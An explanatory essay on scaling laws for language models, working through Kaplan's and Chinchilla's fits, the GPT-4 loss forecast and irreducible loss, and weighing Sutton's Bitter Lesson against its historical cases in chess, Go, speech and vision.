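# Scaling laws for language models, the Bitter Lesson, and the charge that this is engineering rather than science

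## What a scaling law says

Scaling laws for language models are formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relate a model's errors in predicting text to its size, the amount of text it is trained on and the amount of computation used in training. The errors shrink along smooth curves as these quantities grow, so a company can estimate from small, cheap runs how well a large, expensive run will do. People also cite the curves in arguments about whether AI improves mainly by getting bigger, and whether a field that works this way is a science. Supporters of scaling often cite them alongside the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that make use of computation work best in the long run. Many critics accept the measurements but dispute the conclusions people draw from them.

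### Tokens, parameters and loss

A language model works on text split into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the best-known early study, used web text that averaged 1.4 tokens per word and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. From the tokens so far, a language model calculates the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that turn the input into those probabilities.

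Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. A computer runs the model over a large body of text, compares the model's predicted probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions, or reward it for successful answers. The classic scaling laws concern pretraining.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Kaplan and colleagues count roughly two operations per parameter for each token to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out the adjustments, for a total of six. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, according to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). Multiplying those two numbers together and then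 by six gives about 3 × 10²³ operations. The same compute could have trained a smaller model on more text. Researchers call the split between model size and text that gives the lowest loss "compute-optimal", and a scaling law for compute normally assumes a split close to it.

The loss measures how badly the model predicts each next token of text it has not seen. The penalty for a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the loss is the average penalty. Suppose the unseen text reads "she opened the door". If the model gives "the" a probability of 0.5 after "opened", the penalty is 0.69. If it then gives "door" a probability of 0.25, the penalty is 1.39. The loss over these two tokens is 1.04 nats (a nat is like a bit, but uses the natural logarithm instead of base 2). A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero,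 and one that spread its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8.

The loss uses a logarithm because probabilities multiply. The model gave the two words together a probability of 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.125, and logarithms turn that product into a sum that one can average over billions of tokens. With a logarithm, halving the probability of the right token always adds 0.69 to the loss on that token, whether the drop is from 0.5 to 0.25 or from 0.002 to 0.001.

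The loss depends on the test text and on how that text is split into tokens, so the losses of two models with different vocabularies or test texts cannot be compared directly.

### Reading a power law

A power law connects two quantities in such a way that multiplying one by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. The area of a square is an example that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (2024). Double the side and the area goes up fourfold, whether the side was a centimetre or a kilometre. Most of the scaling-law papers in the survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) fit some curve of this family, with a minus sign because the loss goes down:

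$$L = a\,C^{-k}$$

Here L is the loss and C is the compute, though C can also stand for the number of parameters or training tokens. The exponent k sets how fast the loss falls as C grows. The coefficient a sets the level of the curve.

Kaplan and colleagues fitted an exponent of about 0.05 for compute, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10 to the power −0.05, or about 0.89. A loss of 3.00 drops to 2.67, a second factor of ten brings it to 2.38, and a third to 2.12. Each reduction is smaller than the last. Researchers argue over the second decimal place of the exponent because it changes how much compute an improvement requires. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2²⁰) with an exponent of 0.05, and about a thousand times (2¹⁰) with an exponent of 0.10.

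The coefficient matters just as much in practice. At an exponent of 0.05, a better training recipe that lowers a by 11 percent and leaves k unchanged has the same effect as ten times the compute, at every scale.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\log L = \log a - k \log C$$

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −k. On a graph with logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by ten, a power law therefore appears as a straight line, and the exponent is the steepness of the line. Anyone can lay a ruler along it and read off a forecast. The forecast assumes that the same law goes on holding outside the range of the data, and no theory yet backs that up. Simon, Kunin and colleagues expect such a theory to arrive, as the title *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) makes plain, but they write that why the loss falls as a power law,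 and what determines the exponent, is still unknown.

### The part of the loss that stays

Text is partly unpredictable, so no amount of training can reduce a model's loss to zero. If writers continue a passage with "tea" half of the time and "coffee" the other half, the best possible model gives each word a probability of 0.5 and has an average loss of 0.69 at that point. A model that gives "tea" 0.9 and "coffee" 0.1 has an average loss of 1.20. More training could remove at most the difference, 0.51.

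The part that no model can remove is the irreducible loss, and the remainder is the reducible loss. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted curves of the form

$$L = E + a\,C^{-k}$$

where E is the irreducible loss. They read E as an estimate of the entropy of the data, its built-in unpredictability, and the second term as the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. The reading depends on an assumption that they state openly, that an infinitely large model with unlimited data would match the data exactly. Hoffmann and colleagues also include a floor, and split the shrinking part into one term for model size and one for the amount of data.

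Kaplan and colleagues fitted their language curves without E, although they noted that the trend must level off eventually because language has entropy. Leaving out E makes the fitted exponent much smaller. When there is a floor, the steepness of the total loss on logarithmic axes equals the exponent k multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted the measurements of Hoffmann and colleagues and got a floor of about 1.82, with an exponent for compute of about 0.18 (a second fitting method gave 0.16). At a loss of 2.50, the reducible part is 0.68, or 27 percent of the total, so a straight line fitted near that point gives an exponent of about 0.05 instead of 0.18.

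The table extends both fits from the same starting point.

| Compute | Straight line, exponent 0.05 | Floor of 1.82, exponent 0.178 | Reducible part of the third column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.68 |
| 10× | 2.23 | 2.27 | 0.45 |
| 100× | 1.99 | 2.12 | 0.30 |
| 1,000× | 1.77 | 2.02 | 0.20 |

Over the first tenfold increase in compute, the two fits differ by about 2 percent, which is easy to miss. At a thousand times the compute, the straight line has fallen below 1.82, the lowest loss the other fit allows. The starting loss is arbitrary, and the two exponents come from different texts and training recipes, so the near-match at 0.05 illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't prove that the two teams measured the same curve.

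The distortion does appear within a single set of models, though. Barkeshli and colleagues took six models from the public Pythia series, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, and fitted the loss against model size with and without a floor. Leaving out the floor nearly halved the exponent and made the fit's mean squared error almost ten times larger. They conclude that a language model's loss should bend when plotted on logarithmic axes.

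Including the floor, E, creates a problem because nobody can observe it. Henighan and colleagues could estimate it for small images but got no meaningful value for language, even with results from the largest models of the day. It has to be fitted together with the exponent, and a higher floor gives a larger exponent. The losses in the last two rows of the table, 2.12 and 2.02, imply an exponent of 0.18 if the floor is 1.82, 0.13 if it is 1.72, and about 0.31 if it is 1.92. An exponent quoted without its floor or the range of the data behind it means little.

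The floor also affects what counts as a big improvement. Between the first row and the last, the total loss in the third column falls by a fifth, while the reducible part falls by 70 percent. Kaplan and colleagues imagine adding a string of random tokens to every test passage, which would raise the loss by a constant without making the model any worse. The distance from the floor would then be what matters, and even a small cut in that distance might improve quality a lot or very little. We can't tell which from the formula, since it contains only the loss.

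### Three claims that travel together

Public argument about "scaling" tends to slide from the loss to two larger claims.

A scaling law predicts only the loss that a given training recipe will reach at a given scale, and the prediction can be wrong. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call this the "weak" scaling hypothesis and note that it is easy to test, because the law fails if loss stops falling as compute grows. They also find it uninteresting on its own, since few people would care about test loss if it had no connection with what models can do.

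The scaling hypothesis is the claim that more scale will keep producing greater ability. Ability is harder to define than loss. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines an ability as an average score on some task, for a specified series of models, distribution of questions and scoring function. Changing the questions or the scoring may therefore change the curve. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that the "strong" hypothesis, in which new abilities appear unexpectedly as the loss falls, cannot be refuted, because its holders do not specify which abilities will appear or when. That seems right about the strong hypothesis, but it does not apply to a forecaster who names a test and a compute budget in advance, because that forecast can turn out to be wrong.

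In the Bitter Lesson, Sutton argues from seventy years of AI research that general methods using more and more computation outperform methods built on human knowledge of a problem. A scaling law describes how one method performs as it grows, so it involves no such comparison.

The first claim can hold while the other two fail. The loss of a series of models could follow its curve perfectly even if most of the late gains came from better guesses at surnames and the boilerplate in web page footers. The models would then be hardly more capable. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether further improvement in the loss would carry over to language tasks that people care about.

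The Bitter Lesson can be wrong even when a scaling law holds, because the rival method may follow a scaling law too. Sutton's claim is roughly that building in human knowledge lowers the coefficient of the loss curve but also reduces the exponent, so the general method starts behind and overtakes later. In an invented example, the hand-built method starts with a loss 20 percent lower and has an exponent of 0.03, against 0.05 for the general method. The curves then cross only after compute has grown about 70,000 times. If the exponents were equal, the curves would never cross.

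One can accept the Bitter Lesson and still reject the scaling hypothesis for language models, the systems most people now cite the essay for. The introduction to *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, reports that Sutton thinks these models are a dead end. As the interviewer reconstructs his position, they cannot learn on the job, and no amount of scaling will change that without a new architecture.

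Supporters and critics of scaling disagree about whether the curves still hold when the training recipe changes, whether a lower loss brings greater ability, and whether anyone can explain the curves. They also disagree about whether scale can make models reliable, how much of the progress comes from human design, and how long the growth can continue.

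## The case that performance improves predictably with scale

Supporters of scaling rely on measurements and forecasts from three companies. The work began in 2017, when all language models were small by today's standards. Researchers at one company found an expensive mistake in another's advice.

### Learning curves at Baidu, 2017

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu asked how much better a model gets with more training data. They studied translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. For each task they trained leading model designs on subsets of the data, each roughly twice as large as the one before. For each subset they searched for the model size and settings that gave the lowest error on unseen examples. The searches used about 50 years of computing time on graphics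 chips.

In all four fields the lowest error fell as a power law in the amount of data, though the exponents varied widely. They were about 0.31 for images and 0.30 for speech, but 0.128 for translation, 0.094 for models that predict the next character and 0.066 for models that predict the next word. Ten times the data therefore halves the errors in image recognition but cuts the loss of a word-level language model by only about 14 percent. Earlier theory had mostly suggested exponents of 0.5 or 1, and the team could not explain the smaller values, so the exponents had to be measured.

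Within a field, the choice of design hardly affected the slope of the curve. Two different kinds of network gave nearly the same exponent for word prediction. Switching to another optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters, lowered the curve for character prediction by about 5 percent but did not change its slope. This evidence suggests that a better design lowers the curve by the same proportion however much data is used. Hestness and colleagues concluded that researchers could compare designs on small datasets and expect the ranking to carry over to large ones.

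They also argued that scaling is less risky than searching for new designs, an argument supporters of scaling have repeated ever since. They wrote that new designs depend on "unreliable epiphany", while companies can buy more data and computing power with a fair idea of the return. They suggested that companies use the curves to work out how much compute a target accuracy would need, and that chip designers use them to estimate the value of a faster chip. They expected every curve to flatten eventually at an irreducible error, but none of their real applications had reached that point.

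When the language models began to drift off the line at larger portions of the data, the team took this as a sign of bad settings and searched harder for better ones, which usually closed much of the gap. This is sensible, and tuning cannot put a model on a line it is unable to reach. But it means the law describes runs that skilled people have tuned toward the line, which affects how strong the curves are as evidence.

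### OpenAI's three exponents, 2020

Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, has recalled that the company started in 2015 from the idea that neural networks work and improve with scale, and that it took an almost "religious" level of belief to think the improvement would not stop. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie quotes the remark in *AI's Scale*, an essay on the industry's pursuit of size, and describes the 2020 scaling study as a check on whether the belief was justified (MacKenzie, 2026). The belief had a history behind it. In 2012 a neural network running on two graphics chips in a student's bedroom won the main image-recognition contest with an error rate 40 percent lower than that of its best conventional rival. MacKenzie quotes the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's later verdict that the earlier failures were "mainly a question of scale".

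In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues went much further than Baidu had on language. They trained transformers, the network design behind most current language models, on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. To find the effect of one quantity, they made sure that the others were not limiting the model, for example by giving a small model all the text it could use. They found three power laws. The table gives the exponents and their consequences, assuming there is no floor.

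| Quantity | Exponent | Effect of ten times as much on the loss | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | multiplies it by 0.84 | about 9,000 times |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | multiplies it by 0.80 | about 1,500 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | multiplies it by 0.89 | about a million times |

Compute has the smallest exponent because it has to pay for a larger model and more text at once.

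Readers were impressed by how widely the results held. The compute law applied across eight orders of magnitude, and the team saw no bend at the top. The loss on books, Wikipedia and other text that the models had not trained on fell with nearly the same exponent. The shape of the network also made little difference. One with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 layers. Design did matter in one comparison, where the LSTM, an older type of network, kept up with transformers on the early tokens of a passage but fell behind on the later ones. The finding that scale matters more than design is therefore limited to variations on the transformer.

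Kaplan and colleagues used the curves to recommend how to divide compute between model size and training text. Larger models learned more from each token, so the best strategy was to train a very large model and stop early, at about 10 percent above the loss it would eventually reach. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Their fits put the best model size in proportion to compute to the power 0.73, and the best amount of text in proportion to compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model would be 5.4 times as large and trained on only 1.9 times as much text.

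Kaplan et al. compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its molecules. But they had no underlying theory, and they warned that without one it was hard to know when to trust the laws. They also noticed that the laws could not all hold indefinitely. If the training text grows with model size as slowly as they recommended, a large enough model runs short of it. The data law then lets loss fall only in proportion to about compute^−0.03, while the compute law predicts compute^−0.05. The two curves cross near 10¹² parameters and 10¹² tokens, at roughly 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, so the laws had to fail by then.

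### GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, the company's previous model, and its loss was close to the value extrapolated from smaller models. It could also learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability nobody had designed into it.

Within days, the independent writer Gwern Branwen drew a larger conclusion in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020), an essay dated 28 May. The result had surprised Branwen, because other large models had suggested that the curves would start to bend by 100 billion parameters. The essay starts from the "blessings of scale": as networks, datasets and compute grow, training becomes more stable, models generalise better, and problems that seemed to need specialised methods go away. According to the scaling hypothesis, these blessings fully explain general intelligence,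 which comes from simple units and simple learning rules applied to varied experience on a large enough scale.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* also proposes a reason why scale might produce understanding. Storing a few thousand sums takes less of a network's capacity than storing a general method of addition, so a network trained on a small dataset memorises the sums. It can't store every sum on the internet, so past some amount of data the general method becomes the more compact way to predict the text, and training settles on it. The same pressure, applied to thousands of kinds of text at once, would favour general methods of learning. Branwen offers this as a suggestion, without experimental support, and acknowledges that nobody could forecast which abilities would appear when. Researchers have since disputed whether abilities appear suddenly as the loss falls.

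The rest of the essay is about money. Branwen put the cost of training GPT-3 at around $5 million, which is a lot for academic machine learning but trivial for a government or a big company. Models with trillions of parameters would cost perhaps $10 million to $100 million, so someone could easily afford to test whether the trend continued. Branwen doubted that anyone would hurry and thought an arms race unlikely, but was wrong about both.

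Sceptics describe the argument in much the same way. *larger language models may disappoint you*, an online essay critical of the enthusiasts, credits the argument to Branwen among others and says it starts from the premise that loss will keep falling with more compute and data. Its writer expected little to follow from this, and predicted that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. That prediction has held up poorly. Branwen's follow-up of May 2022, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, reported that the curves had still not bent, and mocked those who had moved from doubting the results to calling them "just" engineering.

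### How to split a budget: Chinchilla, 2022

Meanwhile, companies had followed the 2020 advice. Parameter counts tripled, from 175 billion in GPT-3 to 530 billion in a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, while the amount of training text stayed at about 300 billion tokens. In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's DeepMind laboratory reported that nearly all of these models were far too big for the amount of text they were trained on.

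Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of Kaplan and colleagues' error to the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is. Engineers usually reduce it towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss further. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their models, and took the results for shorter training from the middle of these long runs. The learning rate was still high at that point, so the loss was higher than it would have been if the schedule had ended there. This made short runs look worse than they should have. Because short runs matter most at small compute budgets, the ideal model size appeared to grow faster with compute than it does. Most of the 2020 models were also very small, many with under 100 million parameters.

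Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. They then estimated in three ways how best to divide compute between model size and training text. First, they trained models of fixed size for several lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and found the model size with the lowest loss within each. Third, they fitted a single formula to all the final losses. By these methods, the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively, compared with 0.73 in the earlier study. Repeating the second method on two other datasets, one of them computer code, gave 0.50 and 0.53. As compute increases, model size and the amount of training text should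 therefore grow at about the same rate.

The fitted formula is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the irreducible loss. The second is the penalty for having a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for training it on a limited amount of text.

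The best split follows from a little calculus. Training compute is about C = 6ND, so a fixed budget ties the two quantities together: D = C/(6N). Putting this into the formula leaves a loss that depends on N alone, and its lowest point is where the derivative is zero, which gives

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At the best split, one percent more parameters would reduce the size penalty by exactly as much as the matching one percent less text would raise the data penalty. Solving for N and D gives

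$$N_{opt} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D_{opt} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

The fitted exponents on compute are 0.45 for parameters and 0.55 for text, so ten times the compute is best used with about 2.8 times the parameters and 3.5 times the text.

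DeepMind's own model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, was a natural test case. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute. The table applies the formula to both models and to the split between parameters and tokens that the formula predicts is best for Gopher's compute budget. The last digit of a sum can be off by one because of rounding.

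| | Gopher | Chinchilla | Best split for Gopher's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion | 30 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Irreducible loss | 1.690 | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Size penalty | 0.052 | 0.083 | 0.111 |
| Data penalty | 0.251 | 0.163 | 0.135 |
| Predicted loss | 1.993 | 1.937 | 1.936 |

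Gopher's data penalty is much larger than its size penalty. By the formula, one percent more text would have lowered its loss four times as much as one percent more parameters. Chinchilla has a larger size penalty than Gopher but a much smaller data penalty. It also used 17 percent more compute by the 6ND rule, but cutting its text to 1.2 trillion tokens to match Gopher's compute raises its predicted loss only to 1.944, still below Gopher's.

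The gap of 0.057 between the two models means that Chinchilla gives each correct token about 6 percent more probability on average. According to the formula, getting the same improvement while keeping Gopher's proportions would take about four times Gopher's compute. The paper mattered so much to companies because it showed they could get this improvement by splitting the same budget better.

The table also shows almost the same predicted loss for models of 30 billion and 70 billion parameters, so the optimum is hard to locate and missing it makes little difference. Hoffmann and colleagues put it at 40 billion parameters using the fitted formula, and at up to 70 billion using the other methods. My figure of 30 billion is approximate, and it depends on exponents rounded to two decimals.

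The team first tested its advice at small scale. For a budget of 10²¹ operations, the best model size was about 4.7 billion parameters under the 2020 rule and about 2.9 billion under the new one. They trained one model of each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. Chinchilla then beat Gopher on nearly every test. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 percent to Gopher's 60.0. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection, it averaged 65.1 percent to Gopher's 54.4 and did worse on only four. It was also much cheaper to run because it was a quarter of Gopher's size.

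The large comparison was less clean than the small one because Chinchilla also had a better optimiser than Gopher, a slightly different vocabulary and a different mix of text, and the team had only these two comparable runs at full scale. Later work has also revised the fitted numbers. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) is an attempt to replicate the fit from partly reconstructed data, and *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) cites a refitted data exponent of 0.37 instead of 0.28.

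Engineers remember the result as a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on between one and two. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the rule only minimizes training loss for a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use may train a small model on far more text than the rule suggests, because a small model costs less per use.

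A sceptic can fairly say that the best-known scaling law of 2020 gave bad advice and that the industry followed it for two years. Supporters can answer that the mistake was in how the law divided compute between model size and training data, and that the loss still fell smoothly with scale. Small runs, none above 16 billion parameters, were also enough to find the mistake and design a better model with 70 billion.

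### The GPT-4 forecast, 2023

Up to this point most of the evidence consisted of curves fitted to finished runs, but OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast. The company fitted a power law with a floor to small models trained by the same method, none of them with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any of its partial results, the company made a highly accurate prediction of the final loss on its own computer code, which was not in the training data.

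*The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, puts GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If that is right, the largest of the small runs used about half the compute of GPT-2. GPT-4's compute would also be beyond the point at which Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to fail, even allowing for the tenfold uncertainty in their estimate. They expected this failure because the amount of training text grew much more slowly than model size, and the problem goes away when the two grow at the same pace.

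OpenAI also forecast one kind of task score, the pass rate on a set of programming problems called HumanEval. The team found that the negative logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over problems, fell roughly as a power law in compute. The loss is calculated the same way, but with the probability of the correct token instead of the probability of solving a problem. The team left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Before training ended, they recorded predictions based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The predictions were close for five of the six groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

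The report gives no such forecasts for the results that made the news, such as the simulated bar exam, where GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of test takers and its predecessor GPT-3.5 in the bottom tenth. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remain hard to predict, and gave the example of Hindsight Neglect, a task on which performance had fallen as model size increased. GPT-4 reversed that trend, whereas an extrapolation from the smaller models would have predicted a further decline.

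This is the best single piece of evidence that the curves can be used to forecast, but it has two weaknesses. OpenAI withheld the model's size and compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. The company had also built its software and optimisation methods to behave predictably at every scale, because a run that large cannot be tuned by trial and error. The smooth curve is therefore partly the engineers' achievement, as it was with the Baidu team's tuning.

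### From forecasts to budgets

A company can usually afford to train its largest model only once. If that run will cost $100 million, a trial with a ten-thousandth of the compute costs about $10,000. The company can therefore run dozens of trials, fit a curve to the results, and decide whether to go ahead with a fair idea of the loss the large model will reach. Few kinds of research offer investors such a forecast. A new design might be worth more, but nobody can say beforehand whether it will work.

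Forethought calls the scaling laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling", because halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times the compute of the model before. Forethought says that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, a co-author of the 2020 study who now runs Anthropic, were enthusiastic about scaling because people were spending so little on training at the time. Training could become thousands of times more expensive and a large company could still afford it, and a system that could do much of the world's work would be worth the expense.

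In *Three Observations*, Altman (2025) summarized the investment case by writing that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". By this rule, each tenfold increase in resources would add the same amount of intelligence. He added that one can apparently spend arbitrary amounts of money and keep getting predictable gains.

Altman's claim is more optimistic than the scaling laws for loss, in which each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before. Intelligence would rise in equal steps only if the later, smaller drops in loss added as much intelligence as the earlier, larger ones. That could be true, but it is an assumption about ability, and Altman does not say in what units he measures intelligence. "Arbitrary" also goes beyond the evidence, which covers a long but finite range. MacKenzie points out that, if the relationship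 is logarithmic, each equal gain takes ten times the resources of the last.

Altman's answer to the rising cost is that the economic value of steadily rising intelligence is "super-exponential", so he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. If each unit of intelligence costs ten times as much as the last, investment stays worthwhile only if each unit also multiplies the value by at least ten. Scaling laws don't predict how much the value will grow, which depends on what customers will pay and how many companies share the market. MacKenzie suspects that many investors are counting on one company taking nearly the whole market. He cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of $2.9 trillion in data centre spending between 2025 and 2028.

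## Sutton's case that general methods win

A scaling law lets a company predict the cost of a better model, as long as the company sticks to one method. It doesn't show whether a method with more human knowledge built in might do better. Many people in the field find their reason for choosing the scaled method in Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay of about two pages dated 13 March 2019.

Sutton had spent his career on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and he later won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, he says he was giving talks on the theme at least a year before the essay, and that it came from his long experience of other people's attempts to make machines smart. The essay doesn't mention language models, and Kaplan and colleagues published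 their scaling laws ten months after it.

### The argument

Stated as premises and a conclusion, Sutton's reasoning runs like this:

1. Computation gets exponentially cheaper, so within a few years researchers have vastly more of it than they had when they began a project.
2. Building human knowledge of a problem into a program helps in the short term and satisfies the person who does it.
3. In the long run that knowledge stops helping and gets in the way of further progress.
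4. Search and learning can go on turning extra computation into better results, seemingly without limit.

Therefore general methods that exploit computation win in the long run, and by a large margin.

Search means working through many possibilities, such as sequences of chess moves. Learning means adjusting a program based on data or experience. More hardware improves both, even if nobody understands the problem any better.

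Sutton thinks researchers miss this because their projects are too short. If computing power doubles every 18 months, as he assumes in a rough calculation for Sequoia Capital, a three-year project ends with four times the compute it started with. In the invented example from the first section, that increase shrinks the hand-built method's lead from 20 percent to about 18, and the general method takes 24 years to catch up. Anyone who compared the two methods at the end of the project would sensibly keep the hand-built one.

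The premise that built-in knowledge gets in the way needs the most support. Sutton concedes that knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", and his reasons why they conflict in practice are mostly about people. Researchers who spend time on one have less for the other, and they become attached to their approach. He adds that built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale up. His deeper reason, given near the end, is that the contents of minds, such as our ideas of space and objects, are endlessly complex. He concludes that people should build in only the methods for discovering such things. He wants agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

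Sutton's conclusion is more modest than its reputation. He told Sequoia Capital that AI needs "fancy algorithms", provided they scale with computation. In the interview *Richard Sutton*, he calls the lesson an observation about 70 years of history that may not apply to the next 70. He never says how long the "long run" is, so a hand-built method that is still ahead today doesn't count against the lesson. This makes the lesson hard to refute with any single example, and its support has to come from the historical cases.

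### The four cases

Sutton takes his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In all four, methods with less built-in knowledge ended up ahead, but they usually contained more human knowledge when they won than his short account suggests.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second. That search would have been useless without a way to judge which positions were good. Deep Blue judged them with an evaluation function of about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king, which its engineers had chosen and tuned largely by hand. Grandmasters also helped prepare its openings. Sutton is right that Deep Blue's builders relied on search far more than most chess researchers wanted to, but both sides used hand-built knowledge.

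Chess programs kept their hand-written knowledge much longer. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess only by playing against itself, beat the leading conventional program, Stockfish, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. Stockfish's developers added a learned evaluation function in 2020 and removed the hand-written one in 2024, 27 years after Deep Blue's win.

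Go fits the lesson best. Nobody could write a good evaluation function for it, and programs that sampled huge numbers of random games reached strong amateur level and stalled. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 by combining search with neural networks. The first network had learned to predict the moves in about 30 million positions from human games. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which was given the rules and started from random play. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee.

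DeepMind also ran something close to a controlled test by training the same kind of network on human games. This network was stronger at first and better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught one overtook it within a day. The result fits Sutton's account, in which human knowledge helps early but general methods do better later, although here the change took hours instead of decades.

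Speech recognition fits Sutton's case less neatly. He describes a 1970s competition, sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which statistical methods defeated systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. The most successful entry, Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy, did rely on search, but people had specified the network of permitted sentences and pronunciations that it searched. The statistical methods Sutton has in mind are hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states and estimate the probabilities from recordings. They became standard in the 1980s. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, quotes Frederick Jelinek, who led IBM's speech research, as saying that his recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist. Even so, these systems kept hand-written pronunciation dictionaries for about thirty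 years, until deep networks such as Baidu's Deep Speech learned to turn sound directly into letters.

In computer vision, researchers used to program features by hand. They wrote edge detectors, for example, or used SIFT, which describes the surroundings of distinctive points in an image. According to the encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson*, people assumed such features approximated human vision. The network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest learned its own features, but it still had one large piece of knowledge built in. This was convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector at every position because an object such as a cat can appear anywhere in the picture. Sutton mentions convolution as one of the few notions that survive. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) answered him within a week in *A Better Lesson*, pointing to the human design in such networks.

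Later events supported Sutton here. In 2020 researchers at Google built an image transformer that lacks most of that structure and treats patches of a picture like words in a sentence. When trained on about 1.3 million images, it was a few percentage points less accurate than comparable convolutional networks, but with 300 million images it was more accurate. Designers of convolutional networks have since closed much of the gap, so the advantage of leaving knowledge out is smaller than it first looked.

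Sutton's essay does not mention a complication in the vision example. People had labelled each of the million or so images that the 2012 network learned from, so the human knowledge had moved from the program into the training data.

### How the essay became an argument for scaling

In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Andrej Karpathy (2025), a co-founder of OpenAI, calls Sutton's essay "a bit of biblical text" among people who build the largest language models. To decide whether an idea is worth pursuing, researchers ask whether it is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it will improve automatically as computation grows. They take it for granted that language models qualify, and cite the scaling laws as evidence.

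Sutton recommends general methods that can use more computation, but he does not say how much they improve as computation grows. Scaling laws measure this for language models. Together, the essay and the scaling laws give a company a reason to expect its approach to win and an estimate of how much compute the next improvement will take.

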